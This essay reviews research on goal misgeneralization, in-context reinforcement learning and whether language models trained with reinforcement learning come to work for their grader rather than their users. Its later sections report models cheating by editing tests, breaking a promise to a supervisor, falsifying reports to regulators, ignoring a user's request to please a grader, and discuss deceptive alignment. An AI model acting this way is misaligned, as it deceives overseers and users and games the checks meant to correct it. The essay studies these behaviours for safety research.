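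Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest a test of what the agent copies. If the spheres moved when the bot disappeared, an agent that had memorized a path would go to the old positions, while one that had memorized an order would go to the new ones. Researchers could also look for an estimate of future reward inside the network and alter it, as others altered the Sokoban network's plans. If the agent then abandoned a guide it would otherwise have followed, it would be hard to argue that it only copies. However, as with the two lever-pulling agents, some combinations of belief and preference would still produce the same choices.

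As a remedy, Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with a variety of guides, including noisy ones and ones with other objectives, so that the agent learns whom to copy. *Peer Learning* (2023) makes this plausible. Its agents learned from one another's suggestions, and the groups isolated malicious members while still benefiting from honest but weak ones. Training with poor guides may hurt performance, though. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which used an earlier version of the sphere game, agents trained beside imperfect experts did better than agents trained alone, but worse than those trained beside near-optimal experts. They surpassed the imperfect experts in only one training run in five.

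### "What's 6?"

The ambiguity can also arise in a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3. The computer asks for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, so it had not simply learned to ask two questions. But given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had replied.

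The ten examples fit two rules equally well. One is to ask for whatever is unknown, and the other is to ask at least once before answering. The prompt's written description of the task favoured the first rule. Gopher's tendency to follow the second must therefore come from its earlier training or from the form of the examples, in which the computer's first reply was always a question.

Gopher's weights did not change, so this mistake occurred in the learned learning algorithm. The sphere agent acquired its trust in guides while its weights were still changing, and correcting that trust would probably take more training. An example with no unknowns might be enough to correct Gopher's mistake, because it would contradict the second rule. Shah and colleagues describe Gopher's unintended goal as querying the user at least once. This is a goal by their definition, but it is hard to see what outcome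 Gopher would be seeking by asking for the value of 6.

### A runner that ignores the coin

An agent's goal can misgeneralize even if the agent does not learn in context. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's network saw only the current image and had no memory, so it could not learn anything during a level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

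The agent still hits some coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same problem, reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with an invisible coin, their agent's score hardly changed.

Langosco and colleagues asked whether the agent was heading for the wall behind the coin or simply moving right. They built levels in which it could pass through the wall, and all 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. Whether a coin was present had no discernible effect on the critic's estimates. Someone who treated those estimates as the agent's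 goal would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. A network can therefore contain a part that scores situations and still act in a way that does not maximize the score.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more narrowly than Shah and colleagues do. They ask whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed rule for responding to what the agent observes. If pursuit of a reward explains the path better and the intended reward is low, they say the goal has misgeneralized. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that wandered after the starting point changed. But the fixed rules they considered respond only to the type of square directly ahead. A richer set would include "go to this position", which also produces the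 path to the goal's old position. So we can't tell from this definition whether the sphere agent has a goal or a copying rule.

### Making rare situations count

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied what happens when such levels are rarer or harder to learn from. Suppose a mouse scores 1 for finding the cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99 out of a possible 1. If training only gets within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce this policy, which fails whenever the cheese is elsewhere.

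Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent gets. An adversary chooses training levels with high regret, and the agent learns to reduce the worst regret the adversary can find. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 whenever it misses the cheese, so the adversary would show it only levels where it misses until it learned to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst regret is within some margin of the minimum will also score within that margin of the optimum on any new mix of the same levels. The designers don't need to know which unintended goal the agent might learn.

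In their experiments, standard training needed the cheese to be away from the corner in about 10% of levels to produce the intended behaviour, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. In a second game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and standard training needed the cheese and dish to be apart in only about 1% of levels. A third game rewarded the mouse for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in most training levels and plentiful in the test, where a misgeneralizing mouse collected more keys than it could use. Standard training again needed about 10% of levels to have plentiful keys.

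The most advanced method worked in all three games when given the exact best score for every level, even when only 0.001% of levels could reveal the mistake. In practice, a method has to estimate the best score, for instance from the agent's past attempts. With such estimates, it did worse than standard training in the game with chests, because the agent rarely scored high on the revealing levels by chance, so the adversary's estimates of the best scores there were too low.

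This training would not have helped the sphere agent if the adversary could only choose among the agent's existing episodes, since none of them contained a misleading guide. In the mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prevented the failure even with no revealing levels at the start, but only when the adversary could create such levels by editing others. The sphere agent's designers would have had to think of dishonest guides and let the adversary vary the guide's honesty. They would also need a version of the guarantee for games with hidden information, because even an ideal player loses some reward while it works out the order.

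### Goals left over from earlier training

An unintended goal may be predictable even when nobody can prevent it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in mazes. Twelve agents learned one object and the others learned two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which one it reached first.

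The agents' choices were fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and could then predict the preferred object in 89.73% of the pairs they had held back. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Agents also continued to value features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second lacked them.

Brown and Young predict such preferences from the training history alone by simulating how the value of each feature changes. In a simplified version of their model, an object's score is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training on the object raises both values equally until the score reaches a fixed level, say 4. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a black cross, the cross already contributes 2, so black and cross each rise by only 1. Red now has a value of 2, cross 3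 and black 1. The red cross therefore scores 5 and the black cross 4, so the agent prefers its old target to the one it has just learned.

In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects present. The model describes each agent with ten changing values, although each network has 4.8 million weights. When they fitted the model only to agents trained on a single object, it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two. A version that left out the order of training did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than which objects the agent has trained on.

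The scores are behavioural objectives, so they don't show whether an agent compares objects by value or just habitually approaches crosses and red things. Brown and Young could still predict much of what the agents would pursue without knowing which was true.

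## Language models shown rewards in their prompts

Gopher had to infer its task from ten dialogues. A prompt can also give a language model explicit feedback by listing its earlier attempts at a task with a score for each. The model tries again, a program adds the new attempt and its score to the prompt, and the cycle repeats. The model's weights don't change, but its answers often improve. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning, and a recent textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), has a section on it. The model may be working to raise its score, as the name suggests, or it may improve just because it sees more attempts, in which case it could do equally well with the wrong scores.

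### Better answers over fifty rounds

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) makes the main case that language models do learn from the scores. One of its tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed solutions step by step. The same model, with a different prompt, rated each step from 0 (24 is now impossible) to 3 (24 is certain). The prompt for each new round contained the earlier attempts and ratings. The researchers alternated between asking for a completely different answer and asking for one that would earn higher rewards.

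After 50 rounds, GPT-4.1 had solved 90% of the problems at least once. Picking the best of many independent answers solved 49%, and two methods in which the model criticizes its own work in words solved 44% and 47%. In ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini reached an average best score of 88 out of 100, against 83 for the strongest alternative. Performance fell when the researchers set every reward to zero, and also when they removed the rewards and only asked for something different each time, although the second test also changed the instruction.

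In another test, the model had to write abstracts for 30 papers published after its training data ended, given only their titles. The score measured how much of the real abstract's wording each attempt contained. It rose to 0.59 over 200 rounds, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. The model could not have remembered these abstracts, so the scores are the obvious source of the improvement. However, part of the gain could come from abstracts growing longer with each round, since longer text tends to contain more of the right words. Repeating the test with shuffled scores would show how much of the gain came from length.

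Song and colleagues also examined the attention heads of Qwen3-32B, an open model. They randomly labelled earlier attempts at a writing task with rewards of 1 or 10, and found that 597 of the 2,048 heads responded to the labels, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Some heads attended more to attempts with high rewards, others to attempts with low ones. Because the labels were random, the heads must have been responding to the numbers rather than the quality of the writing. The model is therefore sensitive to the rewards, which is necessary but not sufficient for pursuing them.

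Even if GPT-4.1 did pursue the rewards, its prompt had told it to. Unlike an objective that training has left in the weights, a criterion that comes from an instruction is easy to replace by writing a different instruction.

### Prediction errors without a reward

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence of a reward-based procedure. The researchers had Llama 3 70B play a small game for points. The model first chose left or right, which led to one of two places, and a second choice there brought the reward. The 70B model often learned the best sequence of choices within 30 rounds, while the 8B version stayed at chance.

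To find out how, Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few features. One feature correlated (0.58) with the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value a learner expected and what it then found. When the researchers switched this feature off, Llama played significantly worse. Llama's choices thus depend on something like the signal that many reinforcement-learning algorithms use to learn, although its developers had trained it to predict text.

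Results from two further tasks make it less likely that this signal is part of pursuing reward. In one, Llama was given the record of a simulated learner moving around a grid and predicted its next move. Random rewards in the record made the predictions worse, and some features closely tracked the learner's temporal-difference errors. But the rewards were the simulated learner's, and Llama was only predicting the learner's moves. The other task had no rewards. Llama was given a random walk through a network of named points and predicted the next point. A feature again resembled a temporal-difference error, this time in predicting which points would come up later. Switching it off lowered prediction accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

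The same type of error signal appears when Llama plays for points, predicts another player and follows a random walk. This suggests that Llama has a general method for predicting sequences, which it can apply to rewards when a prompt contains them. Like the transformers that only evaluate policies, a model can compute these errors without preferring high rewards to low ones.

### In-context learning as policy optimization

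Two theoretical papers from 2026 ask whether attention could turn scores into better answers. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, show that one layer of linear attention can compute

new state = old state + (η/N) Σ rᵢyᵢ

where yᵢ is a list of numbers representing the i-th attempt, rᵢ is its score, N is the number of attempts and η sets the step size. The layer moves its state towards each attempt in proportion to the score, which makes similar answers more likely. This resembles REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the weights to make rewarded outputs more probable.

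The match is exact only if the output layer has a simplified form and someone first subtracts the average score. Suppose two attempts scored 0.2 and 0.9. Subtracting the average gives −0.35 and +0.35, so the layer moves away from the worse attempt. But prompts normally show the raw scores, and then the layer moves towards both. With softmax attention, the attention each attempt gets depends only on the differences between scores, so if all ten attempts score zero, each still gets a tenth of the attention.

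Kaneko and Baldwin prove that suitable weights exist, but not that language models have them. To look for a similar mechanism, they had five open models rewrite prompts for reading-comprehension and mathematics tasks. Outputs with higher scores gained more probability, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.74. When they shuffled the scores, the correlation fell almost to zero, which they take as evidence that the scores cause the effect. This follows only if they still measured the correlation with the original scores, because a model that followed the scores it saw would have kept a high correlation with the shuffled ones. They found better evidence by halving the output of attention heads that track scores. This weakened the correlation by 31% to 42%, while doing the same to random heads hardly changed it.

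Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement*, study a layer trained to imitate a bandit player. They prove that, with enough suitable data, the layer reproduces the player's choices exactly. In the simplest case, the player's preference for an arm is proportional to

(total reward from the arm) − λ × (number of pulls)

where λ is a fixed penalty for pulling the same arm often.

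Yu and colleagues build a practical method on this idea, though they do not claim that a deployed language model runs the algorithm. An answer to a mathematics problem gets a reward of 1 if it agrees with the majority of the model's own answers. A program then chooses which attempt to keep in the prompt, favouring the one that makes the model's next answers most consistent. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, the method raised a small model's accuracy from 11.13% to 30.05%. Without the reward labels, accuracy was 19.30%. With the labels but without the program's selection, it was 5.77%, below the model's starting accuracy. The rewards contributed, but the program outside the model did much of the optimization.

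### Flipping, randomizing and removing the rewards

If a model tries to get high rewards, false rewards should mislead it. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by comparing four kinds of prompt. The first showed attempts with their true rewards. The second flipped the rewards, so a program that passed 90% of its tests was labeled 10%. The third used random rewards, and the fourth showed the attempts without rewards. The abstract mentions four benchmarks, but the experiments use three: ScienceWorld and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

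In the first experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B built its own record of attempts, over 50 rounds for programming and 10 for ScienceWorld. With true rewards, it clearly did better than in independent attempts. It did almost as well with random rewards or none. Flipped rewards made it slightly worse at programming, but still much better than with no record. The ScienceWorld result is especially hard to reconcile with the view that models pursue their rewards, because the prompt there included instructions to imitate attempts with high returns and avoid those with low ones.

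The experiment does not rule out a moderate effect. With 40 tasks per benchmark, none of the differences between true rewards and random or no rewards was statistically significant. But the confidence intervals are consistent with true rewards raising the pass rate on programming tasks by as much as 7.5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the comparison.

In this experiment, the attempts in the prompt could differ between conditions. Kwon and colleagues therefore also gave each model the same five attempts in every condition and changed only the rewards. They tested six models (Qwen-3-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) on 30 problems from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs.

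| Result with true rewards | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement on independent attempts | 213 | 59.2% |
| Improvement, but random or flipped rewards did at least as well | 133 | 36.9% |
| Improvement, and better than both random and flipped rewards | 14 | 3.9% |

No model had more than two reward-sensitive tasks out of 30 on either benchmark. The total of 14 reward-sensitive pairs is lower than one would expect even if the rewards had no effect. Without ties, true rewards would then come first of the three conditions at least a third of the time, or in about 49 of the 147 pairs that improved. Ties were therefore probably common, for instance where every condition solved the problem. Tied tasks cannot show whether a model uses its rewards, so the low total is not decisive. In the first experiment, where the record grew over time, about half of the improvement on MBPP+ was reward-sensitive.

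### Which attempts the model repeats

Kwon and colleagues then measured how Qwen-3.5-9B uses each attempt. They gave it ten earlier programs for a problem and tracked the ones with the highest and lowest rewards. They calculated how much more probable each of these two programs was when it was in the prompt than when the prompt contained only the other nine. Then they generated 500 new programs per condition and counted how many had the same structure as an earlier one.

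Without rewards in the prompt, showing the worst program raised its log probability by 0.416 per token, which makes each token about 1.5 times as likely on average. The best program's log probability rose by only 0.162 per token. Of the new programs, 34.3% repeated one of the ten, compared with 16.3% when the model saw none of them. Seeing an attempt, even a bad one, therefore makes the model more likely to repeat it.

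Adding rewards changed the repetition in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts:

| What the model saw | Repeated the worst program | Repeated the best program |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Programs without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Programs with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| True rewards, except that the followed program's was flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True rewards, with a short written thought before answering | 1.3% | 5.7% |

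(The appendix gives somewhat higher figures for the flipped condition, but they point the same way.)

Showing a reward changed log probability by at most 0.058 compared with showing no rewards. This is about 14% of 0.416, the effect of seeing the worst program, and it is the basis for the claim that rewards matter much less than attempts. The effect looks larger when true rewards are compared with flipped ones. The worst program's log probability rose by 0.360 with its true reward and by 0.474 with a flipped one, a difference equal to 27% of the effect of seeing the program. With true rewards, the model also repeated the best program more often than the worst, whereas without rewards it did the opposite.

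Position seemed to matter more. When the best program came last, the model repeated it in 13.2% of cases, up from 3.0%. Moving the worst program to the end hardly increased its repetition, so position alone cannot explain the jump. Since both programs kept their true rewards, the model may have responded to a high reward in a prominent place. Putting the best program last with a low reward would test this. The same question arises for Kaneko and Baldwin's results, because their prompts always listed the outputs from lowest to highest score.

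The model was also bad at following instructions about its earlier attempts. Giving all ten programs a reward of zero lowered the overall repetition rate only from 30.5% to about 27%, and telling the model to try something meaningfully different left it at about 30%. The softmax version of Kaneko and Baldwin's construction would explain the first result, since equal scores leave the combined influence of the attempts unchanged. The second result suggests that copying may be hard for this model to suppress, whatever its objective.

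The attempts did not have to work, either. Qwen-3.5-9B had an average pass rate of 0.245 on MBPP+ with ten programs from its own record in the prompt. The rate stayed between 0.242 and 0.251 when the researchers shuffled the lines, mixed lines from two programs or inserted an error that stopped the code from running. It fell to 0.122 when the programs were for a different problem. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model benefits from the form and relevance of the attempts, much as language models can learn from worked examples even when the answers are wrong.

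### Why the studies disagree

The two sides tested different models on different tasks. Kwon and colleagues used small open models and mid-range commercial ones, and say that models with more than 100 billion parameters have yet to be tested. None of the six models is among the strongest current ones. Ability matters, since Llama 3 70B learned a game that the 8-billion-parameter version could not. On ScienceWorld, where GPT-4.1 mini did well, Qwen-3.5-9B had a negative average score with every fixed set of attempts, so it may have had few successes to learn from.

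Reasoning before answering may also make a model more sensitive to rewards. The ScienceWorld prompt asked for an action without an explanation, so the model could not compare earlier returns in writing. In the programming test, a short written thought made the model repeat the best program more than four times as often as the worst. But GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini reasoned before answering and still had very few reward-sensitive tasks.

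The form of the reward also mattered. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipping the rewards did hurt performance. Kaneko and Baldwin found that numbers worked somewhat better than spelled-out percentages, but "failure" has a clearer meaning than either.

Perhaps the most important difference is whether a model can judge an attempt without its reward. A good programmer can often see that a program is wrong, so a reward adds little, just as it added little for the sphere agent while its guide was visible. Judging from a prompt's text how well another model will perform with it is harder. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, scores raised the gain on the reading task from 0.02 to 0.19 over ten rounds. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) likewise reports that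 models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters learned to classify text from rewards even when the labels were abstract, so that a model couldn't tell from their meaning which one was right. Learning was unstable, though, and the models had limited ability to reason about their errors.

If this explanation is right, Kwon and colleagues' results are consistent with the models having an objective. A model trying to write working code, and able to tell when code works, would be right to ignore a false reward. The results also show that a model can improve over many attempts while the rewards in its prompt make little difference, so improvement alone is not evidence that the model is trying to get those rewards.

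### Changing what the reward asks for

A better test would reward something the model would not otherwise do. Suppose the prompt for the Game of 24 still gives 24 as the goal, but the rewards rise as the answer approaches 36. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, 4 × (9 − (13 − 10)) makes 24, and adding all four makes 36. A model that optimizes for the stated task will keep looking for 24. A model that optimizes for the reward will start adding the numbers, and one that only imitates its earlier answers will keep producing similar ones. The experimenters could then change the rewarded target again and rescore the same attempts, to see whether the model's next answers move toward the new target.

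Some small networks already pass a similar test. Song and colleagues cite work by Laskin and co-authors, whose network learned new bandit problems in which the best arms were the opposite of those in training. The layer that Yu and colleagues analyse would also respond to a change in the rewards, because it adds up whatever rewards it receives. Passing the test therefore shows that rewards in the context direct the learning, and that someone can redirect it without changing the weights. A network could pass just by keeping a running total of rewards, so the test does not show that it represents reward as a goal.

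A language model might also switch to 36 because it takes the rewards as evidence that the user mistyped the target. It would still be trying to do what the user wants, but with a different belief about what that is. To separate the two explanations, the experimenters could tell the model that the scoring program is faulty and that the user does want 24. They would also have to leave out any instruction to seek high rewards, so that obedience could not explain the result. A model that understood this and still answered 36 would be working for the score. That is a more serious possibility for models whose developers have trained the weights against graders.

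## Language models that work for their grader

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a grader. The grader can be a program that tests code the model wrote or another model that judges its essay. The model normally doesn't receive its score as input, unlike a bandit player or a model whose prompt lists its earlier scores. It has to infer from the task what will earn a high score.

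Suppose some graders in training only check whether code passes its tests, some also penalize slow code, and some require a comment on every function. A model that always aims for speed will do well only where speed counts. A model that works out what the current grader rewards, and then does it, will do well with all of them if the task contains enough clues. This procedure is a learned learning algorithm, since the model gets better at identifying what the grader rewards as it reads instructions, opens files and runs tests, with no change to its weights. The procedure also seems to come with a goal, because the model finds out what the grader rewards in order to do it.

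But "work out what the user wants, then do it" is just as flexible, and it gets the same score whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Even if such a procedure always comes with an objective, the training scores may not determine which one.

### Objectives stored as pointers

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described two ways a training objective could get into a network. Training may write the content of the training objective into the network's own objective, which they called internalization. Or the network may build a model of the training objective from its inputs, and its own objective may then point to that part of the model. They thought pointing would be efficient when the inputs contain a lot of information about the training objective, because the network would not have to store that information twice.

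A model trained with many graders could store the rule "do whatever earns reward here" and learn what earns reward afresh in each task. Similarly, a courier can follow the single rule "deliver to the address on the label" even though the address changes with every parcel. Making the model serve its users instead would mean changing the stored rule.

A model with this pointer might not have an inner alignment problem in Hubinger's sense, because it pursues the reward that training maximizes. The model could still be dangerous because that reward differs from what the developers want, and a model that studies its grader is well placed to find the differences.

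### Turner's objection

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the idea that training on reward makes an agent want reward. If an agent earns reward for eating pizza, the reward arrives after the agent has acted, and training strengthens whatever computations led to the action. When the agent approaches pizza because it recognizes it, training strengthens that response, even if the agent has never represented reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably chooses reward over pizza when it can have only one.

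Some critics replied that few researchers had made the mistake he describes. Others thought many had treated reward as the agent's target by definition, and that he was right to demand an argument. A third group holds that he is wrong about language models because they hack their rewards, meaning that they exploit flaws in a grader to score well without doing the task. Reward hacking alone does not refute him, because once training has reinforced a habit of editing test files, the model will score well without any thought of reward.

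In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards its actions receive. Developers commonly train language models with these methods, so the limit doesn't exclude them. More importantly, a language model has been trained on text about graders, benchmarks and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward, so some of its attempts will include reasoning about what a grader is likely to check. If those attempts score higher than the rest, training will strengthen that reasoning through the mechanism Turner describes. His argument therefore refutes the claim that reward entails reward-seeking, but it doesn't establish how often reward-seeking will arise.

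### How a habit spreads in training

Evolutionary biologists have a formula for a similar problem. In its simplest form, the Price equation gives the change in a trait's frequency from one generation to the next:

change in frequency = covariance of trait and offspring / average offspring

To apply the equation to training, we can treat attempts as the organisms and rewards as their offspring. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts include reasoning about the grader, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 40% of the other 80. Then 12 of the 44 successful attempts include this reasoning. If each attempt's share of the next round is proportional to its reward, reasoning about the grader rises from 20% to 27.3% of attempts. The equation gives the same increase, since the covariance is 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.44 = 0.032, and 0.032 / 0.44 is about 0.073. Real training takes smaller and less regular steps.

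*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the Price equation on a small policy whose reward depends only on a hidden quality of each action. Some actions also had a trait that did not affect reward but correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. When no action displayed the trait, its frequency could not change. Similarly, if an agent never considers its grader, reward cannot make it do so more often, which is why Turner's argument fits simple agents better than language models.

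In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and co-authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, propose a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It aims to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

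A calculation with invented figures shows why variety could have this effect. Each round of training doubles the relative frequency of every strategy that succeeds on that round's task. Each task has its own trick, which starts at a frequency of 100, while reward-seeking works on every task but starts at 1. After 20 rounds on a single task, that task's trick and reward-seeking have both doubled 20 times, so the trick is still 100 times as common. If the 20 rounds are spread evenly over four tasks, each trick doubles only five times, to 3,200, while reward-seeking doubles 20 times, to about a million.

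The calculation assumes that practice in reward-seeking on one task carries over fully to the others. If none of it carried over, reward-seeking would spread no faster than a trick. *Physics of RL*, which presents an earlier toy model, likewise finds that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts very rare. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires the variety to grow by a roughly constant factor.

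Variety also favours other general strategies, including good arithmetic and sincerely trying to do what the user wants. The difference in reward between serving the user and serving the grader depends on how often graders are wrong. Suppose they reward something the user doesn't want in 5% of tasks. A model that serves users is then rewarded 95% of the time, and one that always satisfies the grader is rewarded 100% of the time. If the two strategies start out equally common and grow in proportion to their rewards, serving the grader is 13 times as common after 50 rounds. But a model has to predict its grader correctly to satisfy it, and if it misjudges its graders in 5% of tasks, the advantage disappears.

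### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests which strategy a real model has learned by contrasting the grader's wishes with other people's. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

Stating the grader's wishes in a prompt could mislead the researchers, because models may recognize that they are being tested. In one such case, a model chose what the users preferred on the grounds that graders would reward that choice. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained models on thousands of invented news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents that treat a false claim as true. The documents describe what someone prefers but never how a model responds, so the models could not imitate a described response.

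Changing one belief at a time did not work. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that serves its users could follow a grader because it infers that its users would want it to.

The researchers solved this by teaching each model two opposing preferences. One copy might learn that the grader wants list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that users want ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies in how often they use comprehensions, in log-odds:

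gap = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the rate when the grader wants comprehensions, and p₂ is the rate when the other party wants them. A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preference over the other party's.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models trained to please a known party. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still favoured the grader slightly on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing lean towards graders. This version did favour users more than the original model had.

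They then applied the method to four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU regulations. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three coding styles and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party opposed it. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on longer programming exercises and on tasks that combined coding with a moral dilemma.

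### A promise to a supervisor

Coding style matters little, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty. In the other, they described a grader that rewards honesty and leadership that wants the task finished.

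| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing, compared with the opposite belief, roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

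The late checkpoint had broken its promise at about the 87% rate before it read any documents, so it probably already expected the grader to reward finishing. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though the documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. An evaluator who saw only this behaviour would have thought the model was unusually honest.

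Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, the grader's supposed preference for comprehensions or loops shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's choices by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version's by 86. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them cannot easily explain the larger shifts.

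### From sensitivity to a goal

The gap measures the grader's influence relative to someone else's. If a belief about the grader moves the log-odds by g, and a belief about the developers' leadership moves them by d, the two copies differ by 2(g − d). The gap could therefore grow because the grader's influence increased or because the developers' influence decreased. The control gives some evidence for an increase in the grader's influence. Fictional EU regulations presumably had little influence on the model to begin with, so it could not fall much, yet the gap between the grader and the regulations also grew.

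A model could follow the grader's coding style out of habit, writing code in whatever way it associates with high scores. The promise test is better evidence of a goal. In one transcript, the late checkpoint considered admitting that it could not finish. It predicted that the tests would then fail and the grader would mark it down, so it decided to promise not to use the tool and then use it anyway. It compared options by their expected effect on a represented criterion, which is close to what the 2019 definition of an optimizer requires. But the researchers chose this transcript because it was striking, and they warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match what drives its actions.

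Another transcript comes closest to Turner's test of preferring reward to pizza. A user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model knowingly disregarded the user. Højmark and colleagues cite similar evidence from inside another model. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 reasons about graders without mentioning them, and does so more as training goes on. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So the model was using that representation, much as the Sokoban network used its plans.

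The documents changed what the models thought their grader wanted, and the models' behaviour changed accordingly. This shows that people can replace the content of the pointer while leaving the rest of the model largely unchanged. Further training can redirect the pointer to someone else, but only partly, as the version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to please users shows. Nobody has identified a separate part of the network that holds the pointer.

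The o3 result has not yet been shown to hold for reinforcement learning in general. The increase over training comes from one run of one model, tested mostly on short programming tasks. Training on documents may also have changed the copies in ways unrelated to their beliefs about graders. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Højmark and colleagues had needed many attempts to make their documents work, and they warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed. Olmo's training may also have been too short or too uniform to produce reward-seeking, which would be consistent with the theory of traits.

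### What the pointer refers to when nobody is grading

A reward-seeker may value its grader's approval for its own sake, or it may want approval because a low score would cause training to change another objective it has. Hubinger and colleagues called the second case deceptive alignment. The contrastive measure cannot distinguish the two cases, since both models do what they believe the grader rewards. If a model that values approval for its own sake became convinced that no grader was watching, it would have no approval to seek, and its behaviour might depend on old habits or on an imagined grader. A deceptive model in the same situation would be free to pursue its other objective.

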